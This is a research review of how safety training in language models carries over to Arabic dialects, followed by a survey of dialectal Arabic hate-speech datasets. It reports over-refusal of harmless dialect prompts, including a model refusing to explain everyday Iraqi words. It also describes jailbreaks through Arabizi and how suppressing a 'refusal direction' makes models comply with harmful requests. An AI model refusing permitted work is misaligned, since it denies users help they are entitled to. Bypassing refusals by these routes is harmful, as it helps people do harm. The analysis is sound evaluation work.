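A model can respond to a harmful request in four ways. It can refuse, give a harmful answer, or give a harmless answer, such as general information or advice to seek help. It can also misunderstand the request, for example by mistaking a dialect word for a similar-looking MSA word, and answer a different question. Only the harmful answer does the damage that safety training is meant to prevent, but a test that records only refusals can't distinguish it from the harmless answer or the misunderstanding.

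The refusal study's main test used the mostly MSA prompts of Mubarak and colleagues, but the researchers also built a set of 730 prompts, 210 harmful and 520 harmless. They used translation models to produce Egyptian and Levantine versions, and Qwen3Guard to identify refusals. Two people checked 30 translations in each dialect and rated 27 as natural or mostly natural. One Egyptian prompt and two Levantine ones were invalid or had changed meaning. The models tested are older and mostly smaller than those in Abdelnasser and colleagues' comparison.

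| Model | Harmful: MSA | Egyptian | Levantine | Harmless: MSA | Egyptian | Levantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 94.8% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.8% | 31.3% | 17.1% |
| Fanar 9B | 93.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5.8% | 7.7% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.3% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 16.0% | 24.8% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.2% | 71.4% | 78.1% | 6.0% | 8.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 73.8% | 77.1% | 4.0% | 7.5% | 5.6% |

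*Share of prompts that each model refused.*

Four of the five models refused fewer harmful requests in both dialects. In Egyptian, the refusal rate fell by about 15 percentage points for each Qwen model, 8 for Llama and 5 for Fanar. Fanar's drop amounts to 11 of 210 requests, which could be chance. The prompts are matched, but readers can't run the McNemar test because the study reports only the rates. The order of the models resembles that in Abdelnasser and colleagues' results, where ALLaM was least affected, Fanar got slightly worse and Qwen had the largest relative increase. This agreement is encouraging, but it isn't a replication because the two studies used different model versions.

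The rise in harmful answers is probably smaller than the 15-point drop in refusals, because some answers that fail to refuse are harmless. The researchers had people classify 44 answers that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with some harmful content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user toward something safe. Qwen2.5 7B failed to refuse 24 harmful requests in MSA and 55 in Egyptian. If the same share of those answers were harmful as in the classified sample, the gap in harmful answers would be about 8 points, or about 11 if mixed answers also count as harmful.

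Both estimates assume that non-refusals are equally harmful in MSA and Egyptian, but the study doesn't report whether they are. The gap in harmful answers would be even smaller if the extra non-refusals in Egyptian came mostly from the model misunderstanding the request, and larger if they came from it complying.

In Abdelnasser and colleagues' totals across all six varieties, Qwen3Guard also flagged fewer than half of each model's non-refusals: at most 22% for ALLaM, 30% for Fanar and 47% for Karnak, even with "controversial" answers included. Counting every non-refusal as harmful would have more than doubled each model's rate of harmful responses. These shares are approximate because Qwen3Guard matched the human labels on refusals only 72.6% of the time.

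Requests that a model misunderstands should be counted separately, because they can also make it look safe. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports an extreme case in Hausa, a West African language. A model with no safety tuning in Hausa was scored as refusing all 500 harmful prompts. But another model rated 96.2% of those "refusals" as low quality, and when the researchers read the answers, they found that the model often hadn't engaged with the prompt at all. It was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. Current models probably understand most Arabic dialects better than that, but a milder version of the same error could make any model look safer than it is in Moroccan Arabic.

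*AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, gives a low safety grade to any answer that avoids harm only because it is incoherent or off topic. The low grade is a useful warning, since such a model might comply once it understands the language better. But counting these answers in the harmful response rate would be misleading, because they don't help anyone do harm today. Reporting the four outcomes separately avoids both problems, but neither of the Arabic studies does so for each dialect. It is therefore unclear how much of ALLaM 2's good record in dialect comes from recognizing harm and how much from misunderstanding the request or refusing too readily.

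### Why Arabizi is a separate question

*Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024) reported that models that handled harmful requests safely in Arabic script could respond unsafely when the Arabic was written in Latin letters.

Script and variety can change independently, so a result for Arabic in Latin letters is not evidence about dialect. People can write MSA in Latin letters and Egyptian in Arabic ones, and a model might understand Egyptian well but have trouble with Latin spellings of it. The refusal study found that script and dialect had effects of very different sizes. Fanar refused 88.1% of harmful requests in each dialect but 43.8% in Arabizi. That comparison is uncertain, because Qwen3Guard was right about only 77.5% of the Arabizi answers that people checked, compared with 90% or more for MSA and the two dialects.

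### Over-refusal of harmless dialect

Refusals of harmless prompts, shown in the right-hand half of the refusal table, may matter more to ordinary users, who mostly ask harmless questions. All five models refused more of these prompts in Egyptian than in MSA. ALLaM refused about 56 of the 520 in MSA and 163 in Egyptian. More than half of the harmless prompts were on sensitive subjects, so a typical user would see lower refusal rates, but the prompts were the same in each variety.

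ALLaM still refused about 95% of harmful requests in Egyptian, but it also refused many legitimate questions. Llama 3 got worse in both respects, refusing fewer harmful prompts and more harmless ones.

Subtracting the table's refusal rate for harmless prompts from its rate for harmful ones shows how well a model tells the two apart. A model that did so perfectly would score 100, and one that refused at random would score 0. ALLaM scored 84 in MSA, 64 in Egyptian and 78 in Levantine. All five models scored lower in both dialects than in MSA, with drops of 5 to 20 points. These results are better described as a weaker ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones than as a greater willingness to help with harm.

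The lower scores in Egyptian may partly reflect a weakness with any text that departs from clean MSA. The researchers also tested a "noisy" version of the prompts, which a script had altered, and scores fell about as far as they did in Egyptian. ALLaM scored 58 on the noisy prompts, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 63, compared with 66 in Egyptian. The researchers didn't record how the script worked, so it is hard to compare the noise with ordinary typing errors.

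ALLaM's over-refusal may also explain why ALLaM 2 gave fewer harmful answers in most dialects in Abdelnasser and colleagues' study. A model that becomes more cautious about all requests in Egyptian, including harmless ones, would also give fewer harmful answers in Egyptian. Their test contains only harmful requests, so it can't show whether this happened, and ALLaM 2 may behave differently from the earlier version in the refusal study.

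Over-refusal in dialect also occurs in larger models. *Mizan*, a test of Iraqi Arabic (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), includes multiple-choice questions about the meaning of everyday Iraqi words and phrases, such as *hassa* ("now"). One leading model, from the more heavily safeguarded tier of a new model family, refused some of these questions as policy violations but answered all the MSA ones. The test was set up to retry after temporary technical faults, so these don't explain the refusals.

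The comparison with MSA is weak, however, because the questions were not matched. The test also had only 20 comprehension questions in MSA, against 50 in Iraqi, so it could have missed an occasional refusal in MSA by chance. The refusals in Iraqi were still errors, since no sensible policy forbids explaining an everyday word. *Mizan* also includes 50 open-ended safety questions, some of them harmful requests that a model should refuse. Human judges have not finished grading the answers, so there are no results yet on how models respond to harmful requests in Iraqi.

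## Why might safety training carry over to the dialects, or fail to?

Developers do most safety training in English and, for Arabic, in MSA. A refusal in Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic therefore depends on the model applying that training to wording it has seen less often.

Suppose an Egyptian asks a chatbot how to read his wife's messages *min gher ma ti'raf* ("without her knowing"). A program called a tokenizer first splits the request into tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The model must then interpret the request, represent it internally as harmful, and begin a refusal. These steps overlap in practice, but they can fail in different ways. For example, if the model misses the phrase about the wife, it treats the request as an ordinary technical question.

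### Splitting the text into tokens

*Morphemes Without Borders* (Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues, 2026) compared seven tokenizers on about 293,000 words of MSA and 128,000 words of transcribed Egyptian phone calls. All seven used fewer tokens per word for Egyptian, although dialect is scarcer than MSA in training text and tokenizers usually keep common words whole and cut rare ones into pieces. The average was 4.01 tokens per word for MSA and 3.33 for Egyptian with GPT-4's tokenizer, 1.76 and 1.69 with GPT-4o's, and 1.24 and 1.23 with ALLaM's.

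The comparison favors Egyptian because the two texts are not translations of each other and the MSA words are more complex. Arabic attaches words such as "and" or "her" to a neighboring word, so one written word can have several parts. The MSA words average 1.80 parts, and the Egyptian words average 1.57. Counted per part, six of the seven tokenizers split Egyptian 3% to 14% more than MSA.

Spelling may be a bigger problem. A tokenizer treats the two Beirut spellings of *qalb* as different strings, so the model has to learn separately that both mean "heart". Transcripts prepared for linguists are probably spelled more consistently than what people type, so the Egyptian figures may understate the fragmentation in real messages.

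However, splitting words into many pieces doesn't necessarily do much damage. Alakeel and colleagues also asked the models to build Arabic words from invented roots, to test whether they had learned the rules of word formation. GPT-4, whose tokenizer splits words the most, got 92% right, while ALLaM, whose tokenizer splits them the least, got 20%. The test was in MSA and the models differ in many other ways, but the result gives little reason to blame tokenization for a safety gap in Egyptian. The study has no figures for Moroccan.

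### Understanding the request

In tests from 2024, models understood dialect much better than they wrote it. For *AraDiCE* (2024), Mousi, Durrani and colleagues machine-translated existing tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading into MSA, Egyptian and Levantine, then had 32 native speakers correct about 45,000 items. The main experiments used four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

On yes-or-no questions about a short passage, Llama 3 scored 85% in English, 74% in MSA, 73% in Egyptian and 71% in Levantine. Most of the drop was between English and MSA. Some models did considerably worse in dialect than in MSA. Jais, for example, scored 57% in MSA and 49% in both dialects on a different reading test. The reading tests had no Maghrebi version.

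Translation showed a much larger contrast. Mousi and colleagues scored it with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. Jais and AceGPT scored 35 to 40 when translating Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian into English, but only about 1 to 4 in the other direction. BLEU exaggerates this difference, because a good dialect translation may use different words or spellings from the reference.

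Human judges reached a similar conclusion in *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024), which tested nine models on the dialects of eight countries from Morocco to Kuwait. Two Egyptian speakers and one Syrian rated answers from GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+. The answers were fluent and generally did what the user had asked, but they were mostly not in the user's dialect. This is direct evidence that the models understood the requests, though it covers only two of the better-supported dialects and 50 prompts per model.

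Newer tests cover more dialects. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2026) contains about 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions that people translated into five dialects. Results for 19 models of 1 to 13 billion parameters differed substantially between dialects. The 15-point drop from MSA to Moroccan on the school maths problems described earlier gives a rough idea of the gap.

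The evidence for the largest models is harder to interpret. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 on 31 prompts, all in Saudi dialect, and counted 466 errors. That is nearly four per answer if each model answered each prompt once. But the prompts are meant to test knowledge that people gain by living in Saudi Arabia, so a wrong answer could come from misreading the dialect or from not knowing the country.

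BALSAM, a large Arabic leaderboard, pools about 50,000 questions in 67 categories, but Alseelawi and Aljumaily point out that neither it nor its main rivals test dialect. They also conclude that models have reached the ceiling of the MSA tests, so a top score there is little evidence of how well a model reads Iraqi or Moroccan.

### Representing the request as harmful

The best reason to expect safety training to carry over comes from research on the "refusal direction". As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A direction is a pattern of change across those numbers. If the same pattern separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in every language, a model doesn't need to learn refusal again for each one.

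Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for such a pattern in 14 languages. For each language they computed it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, averaged them within each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

*refusal direction = mean activation for harmful prompts − mean activation for harmless prompts*

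In an invented example with three numbers instead of thousands, harmful prompts average (5, 2, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 2, 1), so the difference is (4, 0, 0). Only the first number distinguishes the groups. Averaging over many prompts removes most of what is specific to any one of them, such as whether it mentions a phone or a car. The researchers repeated the calculation at different points in the network and kept the direction that had the most effect on refusals.

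To test whether the direction controls refusal, they changed its strength inside the models. Suppressing the direction computed from English made models answer harmful requests in the other languages as well, and strengthening it made them refuse more. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai had similar effects. The results suggest that models use largely the same refusal mechanism across languages.

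The English direction worked in Arabic, among other languages. Given 572 harmful requests, the unmodified models complied somewhat more often in Arabic than in English, but far less often than in Yoruba, a West African language.

| Model | English | Arabic | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 6.1% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 16.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 3.8% | 56.6% |

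*Share of harmful requests that each model did not refuse.*

Wang and colleagues did not test any dialect. Their Arabic prompts came from Google Translate and were therefore almost certainly in MSA. (Mousi and colleagues used the same service to produce their MSA versions.)

A shared direction also won't lead a model to refuse a request that it doesn't identify as harmful. In English, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts were clearly separated. In other languages the two groups were closer together, and the harmful requests that models answered lay between them. Wang and colleagues consider this weak separation a key reason why models are less safe outside English. The explanation is plausible, but their own measure of separation doesn't always support it. In Llama, the two groups were better separated in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), but the model complied with 82.9% of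 harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. They did not publish a figure for Arabic.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the work to three languages with little training text. The results, all from Qwen2.5 14B, differed sharply:

| Language | Not refused | Not refused after strengthening the English direction | Separation of harmful and harmless prompts |
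|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.07 |

Belarusian is closely related to Russian, which has far more training text, and the results for Belarusian were much closer to those for English than to those for the other two languages. By analogy, much but not all of the safety training should carry over to a dialect that shares its script and much of its vocabulary with MSA. Requests in Belarusian still got past the model's safeguards about five times as often as requests in English.

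Tajik suggests that closeness to a better-supported language may not be enough. Persian speakers can largely understand Tajik, but it is written in Cyrillic, and the model Ivanova tested refused almost nothing in it. Similarly, Fanar refused only about half as many harmful requests in Arabizi as in Egyptian or Levantine. A change of script may keep a variety from benefiting from its similarity to a better-supported relative. This is a guess, since Ivanova did not test Persian, and the low refusal rate could also be due to how little Tajik training text there is.

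### Producing the refusal, and why models answer in MSA

A model that recognizes a harmful request will usually word its refusal in MSA. Robinson and colleagues measured this tendency in models' answers generally, with a score that multiplies how dialectal an answer is by how likely it is to come from the right country, each rated from 0 to 1. When users wrote in dialect, almost all the models' scores were below 0.5. When users asked in English for a reply in a named dialect, only GPT-4o scored above 0.13, and only for half of the dialects. Low scores mostly meant that the answer was in MSA rather than in the wrong dialect. One of the researchers needed 14 turns of conversation to get ChatGPT to reply in Egyptian Arabic.

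Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026), in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, found that early versions of ALLaM and Fanar also tended to answer dialect prompts in language close to formal MSA. Pairs of native speakers rated from 1 to 5 how close the answers were to formal MSA. Fanar averaged between 4.3 and 5.0 in the four dialects tested. ALLaM averaged 3.2 in Egyptian and Syrian, 4.2 in Moroccan and 4.4 in Saudi.

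ALLaM and Fanar can write more dialect than they normally do. Explicitly asking for dialect raised ALLaM's score for Egyptian on Robinson and colleagues' measure from 0.31 to 0.63, and Fanar's from 0.02 to 0.38. Their usual low use of dialect therefore looks more like a default than an inability. Robinson and colleagues suspect that post-training is the cause, because its examples are typically in MSA and formal in tone. Cohere's models matched the user's dialect better before post-training than after it, but Llama 3.1 did about equally well before and after, so the effect probably depends on which examples a developer uses. Newer models may also differ, since the instruction data for *Jais 2* includes translations into and out of several dialects.

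Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, found evidence against the idea that models internally translate dialect into MSA. Such translation would let safety training in MSA apply to dialect requests, and would also explain the preference for MSA answers. The paper compared five models' activations for the same travel phrases in MSA and 25 city dialects. If MSA were the internal standard, activations for the dialects should have resembled those for MSA more than those for one another, but they did not. MSA was one variety among many in a dense, overlapping space.

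The method matches tokens by their position in the sentence, but the varieties don't line up word for word. In "I want to go now", the second word is the linking word *an* in MSA but the verb *aruh* in Egyptian. Comparing unrelated words could hide a real pull toward MSA. The finding that the varieties overlap is more secure, and it suggests another way for safety training to carry over. If a model represents an Egyptian request much like its MSA equivalent, the same refusal mechanism could respond to both without translation. This remains an inference, because none of the travel phrases were harmful requests.

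Elozeiri and colleagues found a sharper boundary between MSA and the dialects in individual neurons, the units that produce the activations. They identified neurons that were active mainly for one or a few varieties. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sets of neurons for different dialects overlapped by 0.40 in ALLaM and 0.55 in Fanar. The overlap between MSA and the dialects was only 0.09 and 0.14, respectively. The researchers infer that interventions based on MSA are less likely to transfer to dialect.

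That inference may not apply to refusal. Choosing neurons because they respond selectively makes the varieties look more separate than they are in the network as a whole. About 70% of ALLaM's selected neurons were in its last three layers, where a model chooses its wording. Wang and colleagues found the refusal direction well before the last layers of Llama 3.1. These are different models, but the locations are consistent with a model deciding whether to refuse before it chooses between MSA and dialect.

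Answering in MSA might itself help preserve refusals, because the model can reuse phrases it learned in safety training. No study cited here tests this. Still, developers who teach a model to reply in dialect should test its refusals again afterward, even if their safety data hasn't changed.

### Do the explanations fit the measured gaps?

If weak comprehension were the main problem, models should refuse fewer harmful requests in dialect, and the answers they give should often be confused or useless. Most of the models in the refusal study described earlier did refuse less in dialect. A comparison of two models also fits this explanation. In a later round of tests by Mousi and colleagues, Fanar understood Egyptian and Levantine better than Qwen2.5 7B did, and Fanar's refusal rate also fell much less in Egyptian. But two models are too few to establish a pattern, and Fanar's developers may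 have used more Arabic in safety training.

The second part fits less well, because harmful answers far outnumbered confused ones among the non-refusals that people classified in that study. The raters in *AL-QASIDA* also found that answers to Egyptian and Syrian requests generally did what the user had asked. So poor comprehension does little to prevent harmful answers in those dialects. It might do more in Moroccan, where comprehension is weaker, but neither group of raters judged Moroccan answers.

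Weak comprehension also doesn't explain by itself why all five models in the refusal study refused more *harmless* prompts in Egyptian. Weak separation between harmful and harmless requests explains both changes. If a model represents the two kinds more similarly in Egyptian, it will answer more of the harmful ones and refuse more of the harmless ones. The similar results with artificially altered prompts are consistent with this. The explanation fits the refusals, but nobody seems to have tested it directly by measuring the separation inside a model for Egyptian prompts.

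Researchers could test comprehension directly, and fairly easily, by asking a model to restate each dialect request in MSA, having bilingual speakers mark the restatements as right or wrong, and comparing refusals in the two groups. If misunderstanding causes the missed refusals, they should be concentrated among the requests the model restated wrongly.

Judging by closeness to MSA, safety training should instead carry over better to Levantine than to Moroccan. Measurements of vocabulary place Palestinian close to MSA. *From FusHa to Folk* (Khalak, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) reviews work that compared 25 city dialects and found Muscat in Oman among the closest to MSA and Sfax in Tunisia among the furthest. The paper's own experiments used small models that label text, for instance as positive or negative. Training on MSA helped these models with the dialects, but unevenly, and geography partly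 explained the differences. Because MSA has no home region, the researchers had to choose a location for it. They picked Yemen, and a different choice could change the result.

The request counts from Abdelnasser and colleagues offer some support. ALLaM, Fanar and Karnak each had their least favorable net change from MSA in Moroccan and their most favorable in Saudi. Karnak's net increase in harmful answers was about five times as large in Moroccan as in Saudi.

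This agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three received the same translations, and errors in the Moroccan ones could have affected every model. Averaging across kinds of harm also changes the order, making Lebanese slightly worse than Moroccan for both Fanar and Karnak. Fanar's results for Moroccan and the two Levantine dialects differ by only 9 to 19 requests, which could easily be chance.

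Egyptian fits the prediction poorly. In those counts, models were at least as safe in Egyptian as in Lebanese and Syrian, but in the refusal study most models refused fewer harmful requests in Egyptian than in Levantine. The amount of Egyptian text online might offset the dialect's distance from MSA in some models and not in others. Shared vocabulary can also mislead, as with the Moroccan verb for "I go", which looks like "we walk" in MSA. How much shared vocabulary helps safety training carry over probably depends on whether it includes the words that make a request harmful. In the request about the wife's messages it does, since *ti'raf* ("she knows") is close to its MSA equivalent. It would not help with a request that depends on local slang for a drug or a weapon.

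## What do the dialectal offensive-language and hate-speech datasets contain?

Most dialectal offensive-language and hate-speech datasets contain a few thousand social media posts, collected from places where researchers expected abuse and labeled by a few Arabic speakers. Researchers use these posts to train and test classifiers that detect abuse in dialect, so who chose the posts and who labeled them matters at least as much as how many there are.

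Offensive language usually means any insulting or obscene text, and hate speech means attacks on people for belonging to a group. Some datasets define these terms differently, so the same label can mean different things across datasets.

### Levantine

Mulki, Haddad and colleagues (2019) released *L-HSAB*, the first public dataset of abuse in Levantine Arabic. They searched Twitter for the names of groups that often attract abuse, such as refugees, women and the Druze. They also took tweets and replies from the timelines of politicians, activists and television presenters. They collected 57,058 tweets from March 2018 to February 2019 and kept 6,000 in Syrian and Lebanese Arabic.

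Three Levantine speakers, all with postgraduate education, labeled each tweet as normal, abusive or hateful. To be labeled hateful, a tweet had to contain abusive language and demean its target because of an identity such as race, gender or religion. All three annotators chose the same label for 4,222 tweets. The team dropped the 154 tweets that got three different labels, so the final dataset of 5,846 tweets leaves out some of the hardest cases. About 30% of the tweets in the final dataset are abusive and 8% are hateful.

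L-HSAB scored 0.765 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of annotator agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mulki and colleagues call the dataset reliable, although the scale they cite treats anything from 0.67 to 0.8 as only tentative. The annotators disagreed most about hate, where their background knowledge and personal assumptions influenced their judgments.

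To reduce such disagreements, the team gave the annotators a list of hostile nicknames and the groups they referred to. For example, the list linked "Dumb Party", a nickname for the Future Movement, a Lebanese party, to Sunni Muslims. The list probably made the labels more consistent, but it may also have led annotators to label some insults to a party as hate speech against a religious community.

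For *Let-Mi*, Mulki and Ghanem (2021) collected replies to seven Lebanese women journalists during two weeks of the October 2019 protests. They kept only direct replies so that any abuse was aimed at the journalist rather than another user. Of the final 6,550 tweets, 3,162 (48%) are misogynistic. Annotators sorted these into seven categories, and nearly three-quarters are "discredit", meaning insults with no further aim. Only 17 tweets are labeled as sexual harassment, far too few to train or test a classifier on that category.

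Six of the categories come from earlier work on European languages. Mulki and Ghanem added "damning", for prayers that God make a woman ill, disabled or dead, and found 256 examples. Categories translated from English would not obviously have covered these prayers.

Annotators agreed more on *Let-Mi* (alpha of 0.829) than on L-HSAB. Of the three *Let-Mi* annotators, the two women agreed with each other slightly more than either did with the man. For example, both women labeled a tweet sarcastically offering a slap as a threat of violence, but the man did not. With so few annotators, this could reflect individual judgment rather than gender. In L-HSAB, the pair that agreed most was a man and a woman.

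### Maghrebi

T-HSAB (2019) is the Tunisian counterpart of L-HSAB, and two researchers worked on both. Its comments came from searching several platforms for the names of groups such as Jews and Africans, and for disputed topics such as equal inheritance for women. Three Tunisians labeled the comments, with an agreement (alpha) of 0.75. *TEET! Tunisian Dataset for Toxic Speech Detection* (2021) notes that 3,834 of T-HSAB's 6,039 comments are normal, and adds more abuse with a new dataset, built by searching for words associated with abuse in T-HSAB. This method finds more abuse quickly, but it is likely to miss insults that T-HSAB didn't contain.

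*Offensive Language Detection in Under-resourced Algerian Dialectal Arabic Language* (Boucherit and Abainia, 2022) introduces DziriOFN, a dataset of Algerian comments from public Facebook pages and groups about sport and politics. Boucherit and Abainia chose posts on provocative subjects and collected 10,258 comments written in Arabic script, Arabizi or both. Five Algerians shared the labeling, with two labeling each comment and a third settling any conflict. The first two labels matched on 6,898 of the 8,749 comments kept (79%), a figure that is not corrected for chance agreement.

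DziriOFN uses "offensive" for hostile or hateful text aimed at a person or group, and "abusive" for swearing and sexual content. In L-HSAB, "abusive" covers both insults and profanity. Combining the two datasets by label name will therefore mix different kinds of text under "abusive".

The rules for excluding comments could also lead a classifier to associate French itself with offensive language. Annotators dropped comments written entirely in French, English or Berber if they were not offensive. If they followed the rule as written, the only comments left entirely in French are offensive ones.

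*Sexism detection* (2021) introduced a smaller Algerian dataset about hostility toward women. Boucherit and Abainia report that it has about 3,800 YouTube comments, 792 of them hateful, and argue that this is too few to cover the many ways people spell the same word.

Moroccan Arabic now has some of the largest datasets. *OMCD* (Essefar, Ait Baha and colleagues, 2023) contains comments labeled for offensive content. According to the catalog *Moroccan Darija Datasets*, it has 8,024 comments, all from YouTube. *Moroccan Darija Offensive Language Detection Dataset* (Ibrahimi and Mourhir, 2024) contains 20,402 sentences from Twitter and YouTube in both Arabic and Latin script, and 37.8% of them are offensive. *MDMD* has 42,000 Facebook comments, each labeled for language, sentiment and offensiveness.

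These totals overlap because Ibrahimi and Mourhir (2025) added samples from OMCD to their dataset. If a classifier is trained on the 2025 version and tested on OMCD, some of the test comments might therefore be in its training data. Ibrahimi and Mourhir also removed some inoffensive sentences to balance the classes and relabeled all their original entries, so results on the 2024 and 2025 versions aren't directly comparable.

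*MAGHREB-HOF* covers Maghrebi Arabic more broadly and includes Arabizi and comments that mix Arabic with French or English, so it is closer to what North Africans type than a dataset restricted to Arabic script. *Let-Mi*, by contrast, excludes tweets that mix Arabic script with Arabizi.

### Egyptian and Gulf

Egyptian appears mostly in mixed datasets. In 2017, Mubarak, Darwish and Magdy released 1,100 dialect tweets and about 32,000 comments deleted from Al Jazeera's website. Three Egyptians labeled each tweet and comment as obscene, offensive or clean, but the comments are not specifically Egyptian. In *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) scored 63% of the comments below 0.1 for level of dialectness, which is close to pure MSA.

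A 2018 dataset by Alakrot, Murray and Nikolov has 15,050 comments on nine YouTube videos. Annotators from Egypt, Iraq and Libya labeled about 39% of the comments as hate speech. Mulki and colleagues describe the comments as Egyptian, Iraqi and Libyan, but one that Keleg and colleagues reproduce looks Moroccan or Algerian, so the dataset is better treated as a mixture of dialects.

*From Languages to Geographies* (2024), a study of cultural bias in hate-speech datasets, lists a Gulf dataset of 9,316 Saudi tweets collected by keyword and hashtag. An Iraqi dataset contains 120,000 YouTube comments, with separate labels for abusive, offensive and hateful language.

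Posts from Saudi Arabia are not always in Saudi dialect. Bergman and Diab (2022) sampled Facebook posts from ten Arab countries and had people from each country check them. They judged 74% of the Arabic posts in the Saudi sample to be not Saudi, perhaps because so many people have moved there from other Arab countries. A dataset that relies on location or local hashtags to identify dialect could have the same problem.

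### A dataset balanced by dialect

*Hate speech detection with ADHAR* (2024) introduced a dataset of 4,240 tweets in MSA and in Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf and Maghrebi Arabic. It covers hate based on nationality, religion, ethnicity and race. Each combination of variety and category has at least 200 tweets, about half of them hateful, so researchers can compare dialects without one having far more hate speech than another.

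Tweets in the "not hate" half also had to concern nationality, religion, ethnicity or race, so a classifier can't do well just by detecting that a tweet mentions one of these subjects.

ADHAR contains tweets found by hand using 10 to 20 keywords for each dialect and category, together with everyday words considered exclusive to the dialect. This method makes the dialect more certain but favors tweets with obvious local features. Many ordinary sentences are valid in several regions, as the first section described, and the method would tend to miss them.

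Three members of the research team did the labeling. The person who collected a tweet labeled it first, and a second person labeled it without seeing the first label. The team then discussed disagreements and removed tweets that everyone found unclear. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was above 0.9 in every category, the highest of any dataset in this section. (Kappa uses the same scale as alpha, from chance to perfect agreement.)

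That figure partly reflects how the tweets were chosen. Each one had to be clearly hateful or clearly not hateful, with correct spelling and valid grammar. The spelling rule is odd for dialects that have no standard spelling, and it probably excludes much of what people write when they're angry. The Maghrebi portion also includes some tweets in what the creators call "generic Arabic", which is mainly MSA that doesn't follow all its rules. A classifier could therefore score higher on the Maghrebi portion than on ordinary Moroccan or Tunisian posts.

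| Dataset | Variety | Source of the posts | Size | Abusive or hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-HSAB | Syrian and Lebanese | Twitter searches and public figures' timelines | 5,846 | 38% |
| *Let-Mi* | Mostly Lebanese | Replies to seven journalists on Twitter | 6,550 | 48% |
| T-HSAB | Tunisian | Searches on several platforms | 6,039 | 37% |
| DziriOFN | Algerian | Facebook comments on sport and politics | 8,749 | 52% |
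| Ibrahimi and Mourhir (2024) | Moroccan | Twitter and YouTube | 20,402 | 38% |
| Alakrot and colleagues | Mixed | Comments on nine YouTube videos | 15,050 | 39% |
| Mubarak, Darwish and Magdy | Mixed, mostly MSA | Comments deleted from a news site | About 32,000 | 82% |
| ADHAR | MSA and four dialect groups | Twitter searches by hand | 4,240 | About 50% |

### How the choice of posts shapes the labels

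The percentages in the table mostly reflect where researchers looked. Among comments deleted from Al Jazeera's website, 82% were offensive or obscene. *A Multi-Platform Arabic News Comment Dataset for Offensive Language Detection* (Chowdhury, Mubarak and colleagues, 2020) collected 4,000 responses to news organizations on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube without limiting them to deleted comments, and only 17% were offensive. Neither figure shows how common abuse is in Arabic generally. T-HSAB keeps its classes unbalanced to reflect how often hate speech occurs, but its comments were found by searching for groups that often attract hate speech.

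Collecting tweets by searching for the names of groups could also lead a classifier to treat a neutral mention of a group, such as Syrians, as suspicious. Mulki and colleagues calculated how much more typical each word in L-HSAB was of hateful tweets than of normal ones, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no difference. Insults scored highest, but "Syrian" also scored 2.15, which means it was at least four times as common in hateful tweets, while "Lebanon" scored about zero. "Syrian" probably scored high because many of the tweets come from arguments about refugees in Lebanon.

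Political events also affect what the datasets contain. In *Navigating Dialectal Bias and Ethical Complexities in Levantine Arabic Hate Speech Detection*, Haj Ahmed, Yew and colleagues (2024) found that L-HSAB mentions the Lebanese politician Gebran Bassil more than 1,000 times. They argue that a model trained on it will work less well on Syrian, Jordanian or Palestinian posts, which have different vocabulary and political references. The argument is reasonably convincing, but they didn't test it because their experiments used only L-HSAB.

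The effect of Bassil's name is harder to predict. His name isn't among the ten most frequent words that Mulki and colleagues list for either abusive or hateful tweets, so most mentions are probably in tweets labeled normal. A classifier could learn to associate his name with harmless text.

*Let-Mi* is tied even more closely to one moment. A single journalist received 4,677 of the 6,603 labeled replies, about 71%. The researchers also had to warn annotators about innocent-looking terms, including one that had acquired a violent meaning during the protests. A classifier could learn that meaning from the labels, but the word might not have the same meaning in text from a year earlier or from another country.

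The platform also affects the kind of abuse a dataset contains. *Let-Mi* contains Twitter replies to journalists, which are usually addressed to one person, so it has many direct insults. Comments under a Facebook post about football are more likely to attack a rival club or its town. Researchers who compare a Lebanese dataset with an Algerian one are therefore comparing different kinds of conversation as well as different dialects.

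Some teams have tried not to select posts by topic. *Arabic offensive language on twitter* describes a collection method designed not to favor any topic, dialect or target, and examines which topics and dialects are most associated with offensive tweets. Datasets can't answer that question if researchers chose their topics in advance. However, abuse is fairly rare in ordinary posts, so annotators have to read many harmless ones to find enough examples, especially in a dialect with few users on the platform.

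### Words whose force depends on the region

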